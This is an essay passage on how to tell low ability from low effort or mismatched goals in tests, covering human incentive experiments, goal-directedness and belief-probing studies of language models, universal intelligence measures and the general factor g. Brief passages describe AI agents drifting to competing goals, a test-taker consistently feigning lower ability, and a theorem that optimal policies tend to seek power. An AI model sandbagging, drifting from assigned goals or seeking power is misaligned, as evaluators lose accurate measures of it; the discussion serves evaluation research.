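In 2022 the psychologists Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac reported three randomised experiments with a total of 1,201 people. Payment had no significant effect on scores in any of them, and larger payments did not help more. The combined results suggested an effect of 0.17 standard deviations, or about 2.5 IQ points. Bates and Gignac also found a correlation of about 0.28 between scores and the effort people reported, but people may judge their effort by how well they think they did. In *Is Trying Harder Enough?*, Bates found that scores correlated with the effort people reported after a test but not with the effort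 they promised beforehand.

Bates then offered half of 500 adults £2 if they improved on a second paper-folding test, which measures spatial reasoning. Those offered the money said they would try harder, but their scores hardly changed. PsyPost (2026) reports that he got the same result in a further experiment with more than 1,200 adults, using a different questionnaire to measure intended effort.

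These experiments make it unlikely that ordinary differences in effort explain much of the spread in adults' scores, but they are weaker evidence about people who do not try at all. Volunteers on a paid research site probably make some effort already, and a £2 bonus raised their stated effort only slightly. In one sample, scores rose with motivation only from low to moderate levels, which suggests that moderate effort is enough. Age matters too, since only two of the 46 samples in the retracted analysis were of adults. A bored child who leaves half the page blank could still score far below her ability.

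Animals are harder to test because an examiner cannot explain the reward to them. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse in a maze with cheese. If the mouse has just eaten, it may wander and take as long to reach the cheese as a hungry mouse with no sense of direction, so the examiner would be wrong to call this inability. She could check by putting the cheese in plain view without a maze. If the mouse ignores it there too, she can infer little about its sense of direction from the maze result. Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a stone in place of the mouse. A stone can't move, so its failure to reach the cheese is no evidence about what it wants.

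### Predicting what full effort would achieve

Another approach is to measure the component abilities separately and work out how well the test-taker would do if it used them fully. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, did this with language models. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

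$$GD = \frac{S_{\text{actual}} - S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{random}}}$$

Each S is an average score on the task. The "actual" score is the model's own, the "random" score comes from choosing actions at random, and the "full" score is the best an agent with the model's measured capabilities could achieve. A model that does no better than chance gets 0, and one that makes full use of its capabilities gets 1, even if it performs the task imperfectly.

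In the simplest task, a model gets three, four or five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10%. Everitt and colleagues first had each model measure a single block and recorded the model's errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of that size and always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. Suppose that random towers average 15 cm, the simulated builder's towers average 17.2 cm, and the model's own towers average 16.1 cm. The model beats random towers by 1.1 cm and the simulated builder beats them by 2.2 cm, so the model's goal-directedness is 1.1 divided by 2.2, or 0.5.

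Other tasks required the models to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one version, they were given the heights and only had to produce a plan. In another, they had to carry out the plan while a fifth of their actions went wrong at random and Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted them. The hardest version combined measuring, planning and building. The component tests for these tasks measured how many arrangements a model could think of, how accurately it evaluated and chose between them, and whether it could build a given one.

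Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their capabilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but continued without doing so. One of its readings was 11.32 cm, more than any block's true height.

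Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use of their abilities. On the task with random errors and interruptions, their goal-directedness was very high even though their towers were not perfect. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it, so testing only the whole task would have underestimated their building ability. Encouragement made little difference. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, but they still fell well short of the prediction.

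The method assumes that the component tests show a model's full ability. If a model measured just as carelessly when it had only one block to measure, the predicted tower would also fall to 16.1 cm, and its goal-directedness would be 1. The method can therefore detect a model that tries harder on some tasks than on others, but not one that holds back on all of them. The method also assumes that the model knows how to combine the components, and Everitt and colleagues had to give the models a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

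A score below 1 does not show why the model didn't fully use its abilities. Developers may train models to keep answers short or finish promptly, and a model that stops measuring early may be following that training. Rajcic and Søgaard object more broadly that goal-directedness has no objective measure, because an observer can always describe a goal more finely, for example by specifying whether it is to get this cheese or any cheese, now or later. This is less of a problem for an examiner who has chosen the goal, because she only needs to know whether the model used its abilities for the task she set.

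### Looking at what the test-taker believes

A test-taker may also fail because it has misread the situation. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand and decides to call, which ends the hand and sends the money to the winner. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent Bob by losing to him, and believe, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. She calls in both cases, but an observer who could see how she reached her decision might be able to tell which it was, if they understood what each step in her reasoning stood for.

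Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids with walls towards a marked square. They also trained a small classifier to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, a map of where the model represented itself, the walls and the goal. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Many of the errors therefore look like competent pursuit of the goal by a model with an inaccurate map.

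The figure is approximate because the classifier made mistakes and some moves will have matched the map by luck. On the grids with the most walls, the figure fell to 37.4%, so most errors there had some other cause, such as bad planning or a faulty reconstruction.

On other grids, the model sometimes seemed to head for the wrong object. When Arghal and colleagues added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves on these grids went towards the key. In a maze with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it collected the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% without the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from games that keys are worth having, and that this competed with its instructions.

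### What to check before a low score counts as low ability

An examiner can treat a low score as low ability only with evidence that the test-taker knew what counted as success, wanted it, and saw the situation correctly. The typing test meets these conditions fairly well because the agency states the speed and error limits, the applicant presumably wants the job, and the text is in front of her. Tests that hide the goal fail the first condition by design, so a low score on one may mean that the test-taker didn't discover the rule. People exploring a game without instructions may not be pursuing anything the score measures.

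When the examiner can't assume these conditions hold, she can test them separately. An easy task with the same reward shows whether the test-taker wants the reward, as with the cheese in plain view. A larger reward shows whether it was holding back, if she has reason to think it values the increase. Component tests show which abilities it has but did not use. If the test-taker is an AI agent, she can also ask it at the end what it was trying to do, because its goal may have changed during the task. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), some agents that managed investments ended up stating a competing goal, or a mix of that goal and their assigned one.

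None of these checks can expose a test-taker that consistently pretends to be less able than it is. To rule this out, an examiner has to assume the test-taker has no reason to pretend, or find evidence in how it reaches its answers. Without either, the examiner can still report what the test-taker did under the test conditions, for example that the applicant typed 36 words a minute, without claiming that the applicant could not have typed 40.

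## Can an average over many environments replace a fixed target?

An examiner who doesn't know which tasks a test-taker will face could try to include all of them. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for it averages performance over every environment a computer could simulate. If the average worked as they hoped, nobody would have to choose a target task.

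### From rewards to a single score

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent being tested takes turns with an environment. On each turn, the agent receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, then chooses an action. Legg and Hutter don't assume that the agent understands language, so the rewards are its only clue to what counts as success, like treats for an animal. Every environment therefore has a hidden goal, and they admit that an agent may earn little reward only because it hasn't discovered that goal.

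They also considered an agent with no objective. It might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", they write, but its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. This is why their measure includes goals.

The agent's result in one environment is the total reward it can expect:

$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1$$

where π is the agent, μ the environment, and rᵢ the reward in cycle i. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. One of their examples is a playground slide. In cycle k, resting at the bottom earns 2^(−k−4) and climbing earns nothing, but sliding down in the next cycle earns 16 times as much as resting would. If the first move is cycle 1, an agent that always rests earns 1/16 in total, and one that climbs whenever it can earns 1/3. An agent that looks only one step ahead will usually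 stay at the bottom.

To combine the results, Legg and Hutter need weights. There are infinitely many environments, and equal weights for infinitely many things can't add up to 1. They give simpler environments more weight, and measure complexity by K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it, while a random string of the same length almost always has a high one. Each extra bit halves the weight, so the agent's universal intelligence is

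$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where E is the set of all the environments they admit.

Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5. Agent A earns 0.2 in the first and 0.9 in the second, while agent B earns 0.6 and 0.1. A's score is 0.2/8 + 0.9/32, or about 0.053, and B's is 0.6/8 + 0.1/32, or about 0.078. B scores higher because it does better in the simpler environment, although A earns more reward in total. The same weighting gives Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played only chess, a very low score. Legg and Hutter rank it below an agent that only remembers which actions have earned reward, because that agent learns simple patterns in a great many environments.

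They favour simplicity because of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. A person who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, even though a complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance across many environments, but objects to basing the measure on Occam's razor. The principle helps us choose which explanation to believe, but we need a further argument to show that simple environments should also count for more in a test. For example, a hospital that needs someone to read X-rays has no reason to care more about skill at noughts and crosses just because a shorter program can describe the game.

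### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter measure it on a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. Chess would have a very short program on a machine with chess built in. Suppose another reference machine swaps the two complexities in the example, giving the first environment a complexity of 5 and the second a complexity of 3.

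| Agent | Reward in first environment | Reward in second environment | Score with K = 3 and 5 | Score with K = 5 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.053 | 0.119 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.078 | 0.031 |

A now leads by a wide margin, although neither agent has changed. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) lists this dependence on the choice of machine among the weaknesses of its measure. A theorem limits the effect, because a translator of fixed length lets a program for one machine run on another. But the example needed only 2 bits, and a 10-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of 1,024.

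*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the choice of reference machine can determine almost the whole score. Suppose that in one environment, a particular first action brings the maximum reward forever and any other brings nothing. If a reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, agents that start with the right action score above 0.999 and the rest score below 0.001, whatever else they can do. AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Hutter, gets the highest possible score when it uses the same reference machine as the test, but an examiner can give it a score near zero by choosing a machine that favors an environment where AIXI's first action is the wrong one. Leike and Hutter also proved that any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the top score on some machine.

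An examiner also can't rank agents by dominance, because in the class of all computable environments, any agent that beats another in one environment loses to it in some other. The proof constructs this second environment so that, at the point where the two agents first act differently, it rewards the action of the agent beaten in the first and punishes any other action.

Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their examples are unnatural choices, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller looked for one by asking how easily machines simulate one another, and found that the probabilities he needed do not exist. Another proposal is to allow only machines that need short translators to and from a standard machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. It may not exclude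 much, either. Leike and Hutter describe a machine that makes AIXI follow a fixed policy as long as the policy's expected future reward stays above a small threshold, because AIXI expects to lose all future reward if it deviates. If the threshold is a thousandth of the maximum reward, this machine can run the original machine's programs with a translator of only 10 bits. The translator in the other direction has to describe the policy, but a policy such as "do nothing" takes few bits to describe.

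A better reply is that the choice of machine matters less for some comparisons. Legg and Hutter expect that switching from one simple machine to another would have little effect on the scores of highly intelligent agents, and they found that the order of their simple example agents was fairly stable across natural choices of machine. This is plausible when one agent is ahead in nearly all the environments that carry much weight. The reply doesn't help with agents like A and B, each of which does better than the other in some environments.

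A bad choice of reference machine also does less harm in pure prediction. A program that predicts a sequence receives the correct answer after each prediction, so it makes only a limited number of extra mistakes. An agent that acts, however, may never try the action that would reveal its mistake.

Even if everyone agreed on a machine, nobody could calculate the score, because no program can compute K for every environment. A short program that is still running might eventually produce the environment or run forever, and no general method can determine which. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) describe the measure as only asymptotically computable and warn that building a practical test from it is not straightforward.

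Hernández-Orallo had already built a narrower test, the C-Test, which replaces K with a computable measure that also counts running time. It consists of letter series like those in IQ tests. The series "a, d, g, j", which continues with "m", has a complexity of 9, and the series "c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d", which continues with "d", has a complexity of 14. Every question has one answer that is much simpler than the alternatives, which makes the choice of reference machine less important. Legg and Hutter object that the C-Test leaves out interaction, since the test-taker only completes patterns and never has to act to find something out.

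### Sorting tasks by difficulty

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, give up the single score. They arrange tasks by difficulty and plot the share that an agent solves at each level. The area under this curve is the agent's *capability*:

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\, dh$$

where ψ(h) is the average result on tasks of difficulty h. An examiner can add a hundred easy questions without changing the capability of someone who solves all the easy ones, whereas an ordinary average would go up.

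*Generality* depends on the shape of the curve. An agent is fully general if it solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measure departures from this pattern by the *spread*, which can be written as

$$S = \sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \Psi^2}$$

and define generality as 1/S. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. One agent solves every task up to 5 and none above, so its capability is 5, its spread is 0, and its generality is infinite. Another solves half the tasks at every level. Its capability is also 5, but its spread is 5 and its generality only 0.2.

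Measuring capability and generality separately identifies specialists that an average would miss. On letter series like those in the C-Test, a program that looked for arithmetic progressions had higher capability but lower generality than one of the people tested. It solved some hard series that followed its pattern but failed easy ones that didn't. Conversely, an agent that solves every trivial task and nothing else is very general but not very capable.

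Neither measure depends on how other test-takers did, if the examiner can rate difficulty independently. But the result then depends on which rating the examiner uses. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that sort irises into three species. In one analysis, they rated each flower's difficulty by how many of its closest lookalikes belonged to other species. In another, they rated it by how many questions a decision tree needed to classify the flower. The most general program was different in the two analyses.

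The examiner also has to choose and weight the tasks at each level of difficulty, because ψ(h) is itself an average. Sorting by difficulty only removes the need to weight easy tasks against hard ones. In another of their examples, an agent fails every question from one of four subject areas, which lowers its curve at every level. If the examiner had left that subject out, the same agent would have looked perfectly general.

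### Rewarding efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires skills instead of how skilled it is. For one task and one course of training, his formula can be simplified to

$$\text{contribution} = w \cdot \frac{G}{P + E}$$

where w is the value placed on the task, G is the generalisation difficulty, P stands for the system's priors and E for its experience. Priors are the relevant knowledge that the system has before training starts, and experience is the relevant information it gains during training. Generalisation difficulty is high when the training material leaves much of the solution open. If two systems reach the same standard on a task with G = 0.6, and one has P = 0.1 and E = 0.3 while the other has P = 0.5 and E = 0.7, the first gets 1.5 times w and the second 0.5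 times w.

Sanghi and Dowe's IQ-test program rates low by this formula. Its ready-made methods made P high, and G was low because the test required little beyond those methods.

Chollet averages the contributions over a defined scope of tasks and weights each by its value, so the formula still contains a target, set by the scope and the weights w. He defines the other terms through the lengths of shortest programs, which again raises the problems of choosing a reference machine and computing K. In practice, an examiner can estimate P and E for a small system trained on known data, but she may not even be able to tell whether a puzzle is new to a model trained on much of the internet. His ARC benchmark tries to limit this problem by using puzzles that need little prior knowledge.

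### Averaging over goals

Alexander Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. They define the POWER of a state as the average value that an optimal agent could obtain from it, taken over many reward functions. Without some scaling terms, this is

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s) \propto \mathbf{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[V_R^*(s)\big]$$

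where s is the state, R a reward function drawn from the distribution 𝒟, and V* the best total reward obtainable from then on.

Suppose an agent in a building has to settle in one room for good, and each room's value is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The best value it can get averages 1/2 from a corridor that leads to one room and 3/4 from a junction that leads to three, because at the junction it can pick the best one. The junction is therefore better for an agent that doesn't yet know what it will want, much as savings are useful to someone who hasn't decided what to buy.

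The comparison still needs a distribution over goals. If only the room at the end of the corridor ever has any value, the corridor is better. Turner and colleagues reduce this dependence by relabelling the outcomes. They prove that if one state offers the same kinds of options as another and more, the first has at least as much POWER as the second under most relabellings of any given distribution. "Most" here means counting each relabelling equally, but an examiner may have good reason to think that some goals are more likely than others.

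POWER also measures the position rather than the player's ability, because V* assumes perfect play. A novice and a grandmaster who take over the same chess position have the same POWER. To measure ability, an examiner would have to replace V* with what the test-taker achieves when given each goal. She would then be averaging over goals instead of tasks, and would still need to choose the weights.

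### Generated tasks in practice

XLand, which DeepMind described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), is the closest anyone has come to running an average over many environments on a large scale. It generated three-dimensional worlds with ramps, platforms and movable objects, along with games to play in them. Agents were told their goals, which could be to stand near a purple cube or to see an opponent without being seen. An agent in the final generation trained on about 3.4 million different tasks. DeepMind then tested it on held-out generated tasks and on hand-made games such as hide and seek and capture the flag.

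A reward of 5 might be excellent in one game and poor in another, so instead of using the mean reward, the researchers divided each result by an estimate of the best that trained agents could achieve on that task. They then sorted the results and compared agents at successive percentiles, from the worst tasks up to the median. An agent with 0 at the 10th percentile got nothing on at least a tenth of the tasks, and high scores on other tasks could not raise its score at that percentile.

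An agent can be ahead at every percentile and still be behind on some tasks. Suppose one agent scores 0.3 on climbing and 0.9 on hiding, while another scores 0.8 on climbing and 0.2 on hiding. The first has the higher minimum and maximum scores, but an employer who needs a climber should choose the second. The percentiles also depend on how often the generator produces each kind of game. The agents' results support claims about moving around and handling objects in XLand-like worlds, but not about reading a contract.

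Xu and Ren (2022), in *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI*, wanted a generator whose worlds would be unfamiliar to developers as well, so that developers could not build their own solutions into the system. They propose generating worlds whose laws of cause and effect differ from ours and partly change over time. Each problem consists of the current state of some objects and a target state. Developers may study each world after the test, because what they learn about it need not apply to the next. The score would combine how quickly an agent adapts, how well it eventually does, and how little it loses when the laws change. Xu and Ren did not build such a world or specify how to combine the three measures, so an agent that adapts quickly but reaches a mediocre level could rank above or below one that adapts slowly but eventually does very well.

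In November 2025, Google DeepMind presented SIMA 2, an agent that follows instructions in video games. DeepMind tested it in games left out of its training and in worlds that another model, Genie 3, generated from text or an image. XLand's designers wrote the rules that produced its tasks, so an outsider could have read them. Genie 3 learned to generate worlds from data, so nobody can list the worlds it might produce or say how likely each one is. This makes the tests harder to prepare for, but it also makes it harder to say what an average over them represents.

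### Generality as multitask learning

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that examiners should measure the generality of language models directly instead of trying to measure their intelligence. They reject the assumptions that a fixed set of tasks can stand for intelligence and that a single underlying trait explains success. They define generality as a model's expected performance on tasks drawn from a distribution Q, and treat achieving it as a problem of *multitask learning*, in which a system learns many tasks together and uses what the tasks have in common.

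To show that generality needs neither assumption, they imagine engineers whose robots must play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer prepares her robot for all three sports and succeeds. Another assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and her robot fails at polo. But the first engineer knew that polo was one of the sports. Otherwise she would have had to guess which sports to include, and her robot might have failed too.

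The mathematical part of their case is an error bound. A model's error on a sample of examples usually differs from its true error, and for a single task learning theory limits the gap to the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{C + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

where m is the number of examples, C measures how flexible the learner is, and δ is the chance that the limit fails. Dhar and colleagues state that with n tasks the bound shrinks by a factor of about √n. If the margin for one task were 0.20, it would be 0.05 for sixteen. The gain resembles that of a larger opinion poll. It makes the estimate more reliable without making the model any better, so a model that fails 40% of its tasks can have a very narrow margin.

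An average can hide very different patterns of success, so Dhar and colleagues add a measure of spread. They say it follows the 2021 measure, but their formula is different. It measures how far the solved tasks lie from their own average difficulty, so an agent counts as more general if its successes fall within a narrow band. An agent that solves everything between difficulty 9 and 10 and nothing easier has a spread of about 0.29, while one that solves everything from 0 to 5 has a spread of about 3.23 and counts as far less general. The 2021 formula gives the first agent 4.24 and the second 0, correctly ranking the second as more general.

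The error bound still depends on Q, though not on this formula. The guarantee covers new tasks only if they come from the same distribution as the tasks in the test. Dhar and colleagues say that an examiner needs only a "diverse and representative sample of tasks", but a sample can be representative only of a particular set of tasks. If she samples sixteen racket sports and the robot's owner takes up polo, she can't use the narrow margin to predict how well the robot will play.

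## Does the general factor in human test scores free a test from its tasks?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look nothing alike. Psychologists call this pattern the *positive manifold*. In 1904 Charles Spearman attributed it to a general factor, or g. Kell and Lang (2017) report in *Specific Abilities in the Workplace* that he sometimes equated g with "mental energy". If he was right, an examiner who doesn't know what a test-taker will later have to do could measure g with whatever tasks are convenient and apply the result to all the others.

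### One factor behind three tests

In Spearman's model, a test score has one part that depends on g and another that is particular to the test. If every score has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the model is

$$x_i = \lambda_i\, g + e_i, \qquad r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j$$

where xᵢ is a person's score on test i, g is her level on the general factor, and eᵢ is the part particular to the test. The *loading* λᵢ is the test's correlation with g. Two tests have nothing in common except g, so their correlation rᵢⱼ is the product of their loadings. If a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8, an arithmetic test 0.7 and a shape-rotation test 0.6, the three correlations are 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42.

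An examiner sees only the correlations and has to calculate the loadings from them. The square of the vocabulary loading is 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42, or 0.64, so the loading is 0.8 again. Checking the model requires a fourth test, because almost any three positive correlations produce three loadings in this way. If the fourth test's loading is 0.5, it correlates 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 with the others. Under the model, the products 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.42 × 0.40 must be equal, and each is 0.168.

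Real scores often fail this check, because tests with similar content, such as two vocabulary tests, correlate more than their loadings on g predict. In the 1930s the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed seven separate abilities instead of g. As Kell and Lang recount, scores on tests of these abilities also correlated with one another, and most psychologists now use a hierarchy with individual tests at the bottom, group factors such as verbal or spatial ability in the middle, and g at the top.

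### The same correlations from many causes

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the positive manifold does not require a general cause. In his model, the mind has a large number of independent elements, and each test draws on a random sample of them. Suppose there are 10,000 elements, all equally variable, and a person's score is the sum of her values on the elements that the test uses. If the vocabulary test uses 6,400 elements and the arithmetic test uses 4,900, they will share about 49% of the 6,400, or 3,136. The correlation between the two tests is the number of shared elements divided by the square root of 6,400 × 4,900, which is 3,136 / 5,600, or about 0.56.

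| Pair of tests | One general factor | Thomson's sampling model |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and arithmetic | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 3,136 / 5,600 = 0.56 |
| Vocabulary and rotation | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 2,304 / 4,800 = 0.48 |
| Arithmetic and rotation | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 1,764 / 4,200 = 0.42 |

The correlations are identical, so an examiner can't use them to decide whether there is one cause or thousands.

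Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006, called *mutualism*. On this account, abilities start out independent and strengthen one another as a child develops. For example, a child who knows more words finds reading easier, and reading teaches her more words. With two abilities, growth stops when

$$x_1 = K_1 + c\,x_2, \qquad x_2 = K_2 + c\,x_1$$

where K₁ and K₂ are the levels each ability would reach alone, and c is how much each helps the other. If K₁ and K₂ are unrelated and equally variable, the abilities end up with a correlation of 2c/(1 + c²). A modest c of 0.3 gives 0.55, although nothing general caused it.

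*Process overlap theory*, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, is closer to Thomson's model. It also holds that each test draws on several processes, but that some of these, such as controlling attention and holding information in mind, are needed for far more tests than others. Strength in other processes can't make up for a weakness in one of these, whereas in Thomson's model the elements add up.

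Kell and Lang note that many models without a general cause fit the data as well as the usual hierarchy does. The choice between these models may not matter for prediction. Performance would correlate 0.40 with the vocabulary test both in a job that draws on 25% of Thomson's elements and in a job with a loading of 0.5 on g. But both figures are based on the assumption that the job depends on the same general factor, or the same pool of elements, as the tests. Correlations among the tests can't establish this, so checking it requires data on job performance.

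### Does the choice of tests matter?

Spearman concluded from his model that the content of a test hardly matters for measuring g, as long as the test correlates strongly enough with g. He called this the *indifference of the indicator*. When an examiner adds up many scores, the parts particular to each test tend to cancel out. One test with a loading of 0.6 correlates 0.6 with g, but the total of ten such tests correlates 0.92 with g. The totals of two such ten-test batteries, with no test in common, would correlate 0.85 with each other.

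Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) tested the claim directly in *Just one g*. They used data from 436 adults, mostly twins who had grown up apart, along with spouses and other relatives. The adults took 42 tests from three batteries, whose developers had different ideas of what mental ability consists of. One battery emphasised inductive reasoning and verbal knowledge, and another emphasised patterns and reasoning without words. The third, the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, was more balanced and mostly required people to produce answers instead of choosing from a list. Johnson and colleagues fitted a separate hierarchy of factors to each battery and estimated the correlations between the three general factors at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

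*Still just 1 g* (Johnson, te Nijenhuis and Bouchard, 2008) repeated the exercise with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries, which included many tests of perception and dexterity but few verbal ones. Four of the general factors correlated at least 0.95 with one another. The fifth, from the Cattell Culture Fair Test, had correlations with the others as low as 0.77. That test consists of four very similar pattern puzzles. The choice of tests therefore matters less in a varied battery than in one made of similar puzzles, whose particular content doesn't cancel out.

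The choice matters even more when an employer uses a single test, because one test may measure g well and another hardly at all. In the 2004 data, a test of working out relationships in a family tree had a loading of 0.85 on g, and three vocabulary tests had loadings of 0.81 or 0.82. A slightly modified form of Raven's matrices, a pattern puzzle that many psychologists regard as the purest measure of g, had a loading of only 0.67. Tracing a path through a grid of dots had a loading of 0.31. Squaring the loadings shows that g accounts for 72% of the differences in scores on the family-tree test and about 10% on the dots test.

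### Factors agree more closely than scores

Floyd, Reynolds and colleagues (2013), in *Are the General Factors From Different Child And Adolescent Intelligence Tests the Same?*, compared the general factors of six intelligence tests that school psychologists use. They had five samples of between 83 and 200 children and adolescents, each of whom had taken at least two of the tests. They expected every correlation between general factors to exceed 0.95, but found 0.97, 0.95, 1.00, 0.89 and 0.92. The two lowest correlations came from the smallest samples, and both involved the same test, so either chance or that test could explain them.

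Floyd and colleagues also used a different method from Johnson and colleagues. If two batteries both measure verbal ability, their scores will agree partly for that reason, and if a model leaves this out, the agreement may be wrongly attributed to g. Floyd and colleagues allowed for such links and found that omitting them inflated the correlations between general factors. Johnson and colleagues had reported that loosening the restrictions between batteries did not lower their correlations. Both sets of results still show that varied batteries rank people on g in nearly the same order. Similar models comparing g with a general factor in school achievement gave a median correlation of only 0.80, so the method does not guarantee such close agreement.

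But a general factor is estimated by a statistical model that removes the errors of individual tests. Employers and schools use actual scores, and the IQs from these tests correlated only 0.76 on average. Correcting for unreliable measurement raised this to 0.82. Floyd and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to "psychometric sampling error", Arthur Jensen's term for the error that arises when a battery includes too many tests of some abilities and too few of others. With a correlation of 0.76, a child who scores 130 on one test can expect about 123 on another, with a typical error of nearly 10 points. Two examiners using different tests could therefore make different decisions about the same child, even if both accept that g exists.

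### One general factor or two

Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026), in *More than “just 1 g”?*, accept that the batteries agree but argue that they measure two kinds of g. They reanalysed results on 66 tests from 3,927 children and adolescents. The group factor for *fluid* ability (reasoning about unfamiliar problems) loaded 0.99 on g, while the factor for *crystallised* ability (which rests on acquired knowledge) loaded 0.81. Yet individual knowledge tests loaded slightly higher on g than individual reasoning tests, with averages of 0.71 and 0.66.

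Sarraf and colleagues regard this as a paradox. To resolve it, they propose that fluid tests reflect a general cause, while crystallised (knowledge) tests jointly form a second g, which sums up many influences without causing anything. As support, they report that the knowledge tests are more closely connected to one another. They also found that genetic influences acted more directly on the knowledge tests in three of four datasets, although the size of the difference varied widely.

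The paradox doesn't require two kinds of g. In a hierarchical model, a test's loading on g is its loading on the group factor multiplied by the group factor's loading on g. The reported averages fit if knowledge tests load about 0.88 on their group factor (0.88 × 0.81 = 0.71) and reasoning tests load about 0.67 on theirs (0.67 × 0.99 = 0.66). Knowledge tests would only have to resemble one another more than reasoning tests do, and their closer connections are a further sign that they do. The genetic results are more independent evidence, but they are too uneven to establish a second g.

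### What g leaves out

The general factor, g, describes differences between people in a particular population. If everyone's vocabulary doubled, their ranks, the correlations and the loadings would all stay the same, even though everyone would know more words. An ability that everyone has to the same degree, such as recognising a face as a face, adds nothing to g, however important it is. Factor analysis cannot find g in one person's scores alone. General factors in AI scores likewise describe differences among the models compared.

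The strength of the factor depends on the population too. In a group whose spread in g is half that of the general population, the correlation between the vocabulary and arithmetic tests, with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, falls from 0.56 to 0.24, although the tests and the people in the group are unchanged. An examiner who studied only this group would find a much weaker general factor.

The other limit comes from the choice of tests. Floyd and colleagues define the positive manifold as a pattern among tasks whose results depend on mental processing and not on sharp senses or motor skill. Psychologists therefore decide what counts as mental before they calculate any correlation. Johnson and colleagues excluded a test of aesthetic judgment from their analysis because they considered it not directly relevant to cognitive ability. They had also skipped some other tests, including tests of drawing,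 originality and social perception, to save time. Their results therefore can't show whether the omitted tests correlate with the rest.

Spearman's claim therefore holds only within limits. An examiner who wants to rank people by g can choose mental tests fairly freely, provided she uses many different ones. But she still relies on a set of tasks that psychologists have defined by their idea of what counts as mental. Whether a warehouse or air force job belongs with that set is a separate question, and employers have collected a great deal of evidence on it.

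### Predicting work the test does not describe

From the 1950s to the 1980s, the US Employment Service compared workers' job performance with their scores on its General Aptitude Test Battery. The battery's measure of "general learning ability" combines vocabulary, arithmetic reasoning and three-dimensional space, and does not describe the work in any of the 446 occupations where the service tried it. Psychologists call the correlation between such a score and job performance the score's *validity* for the job, a narrower meaning than the word has in debates about what a test measures.

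In 1984, John and Ronda Hunter combined 515 of these studies, with 38,620 people, and estimated an average validity of 0.45 for job performance and 0.54 for success in training. Validity varied between groups of jobs but never came near zero. In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter gave 0.51 for job performance in a summary that became the standard reference.

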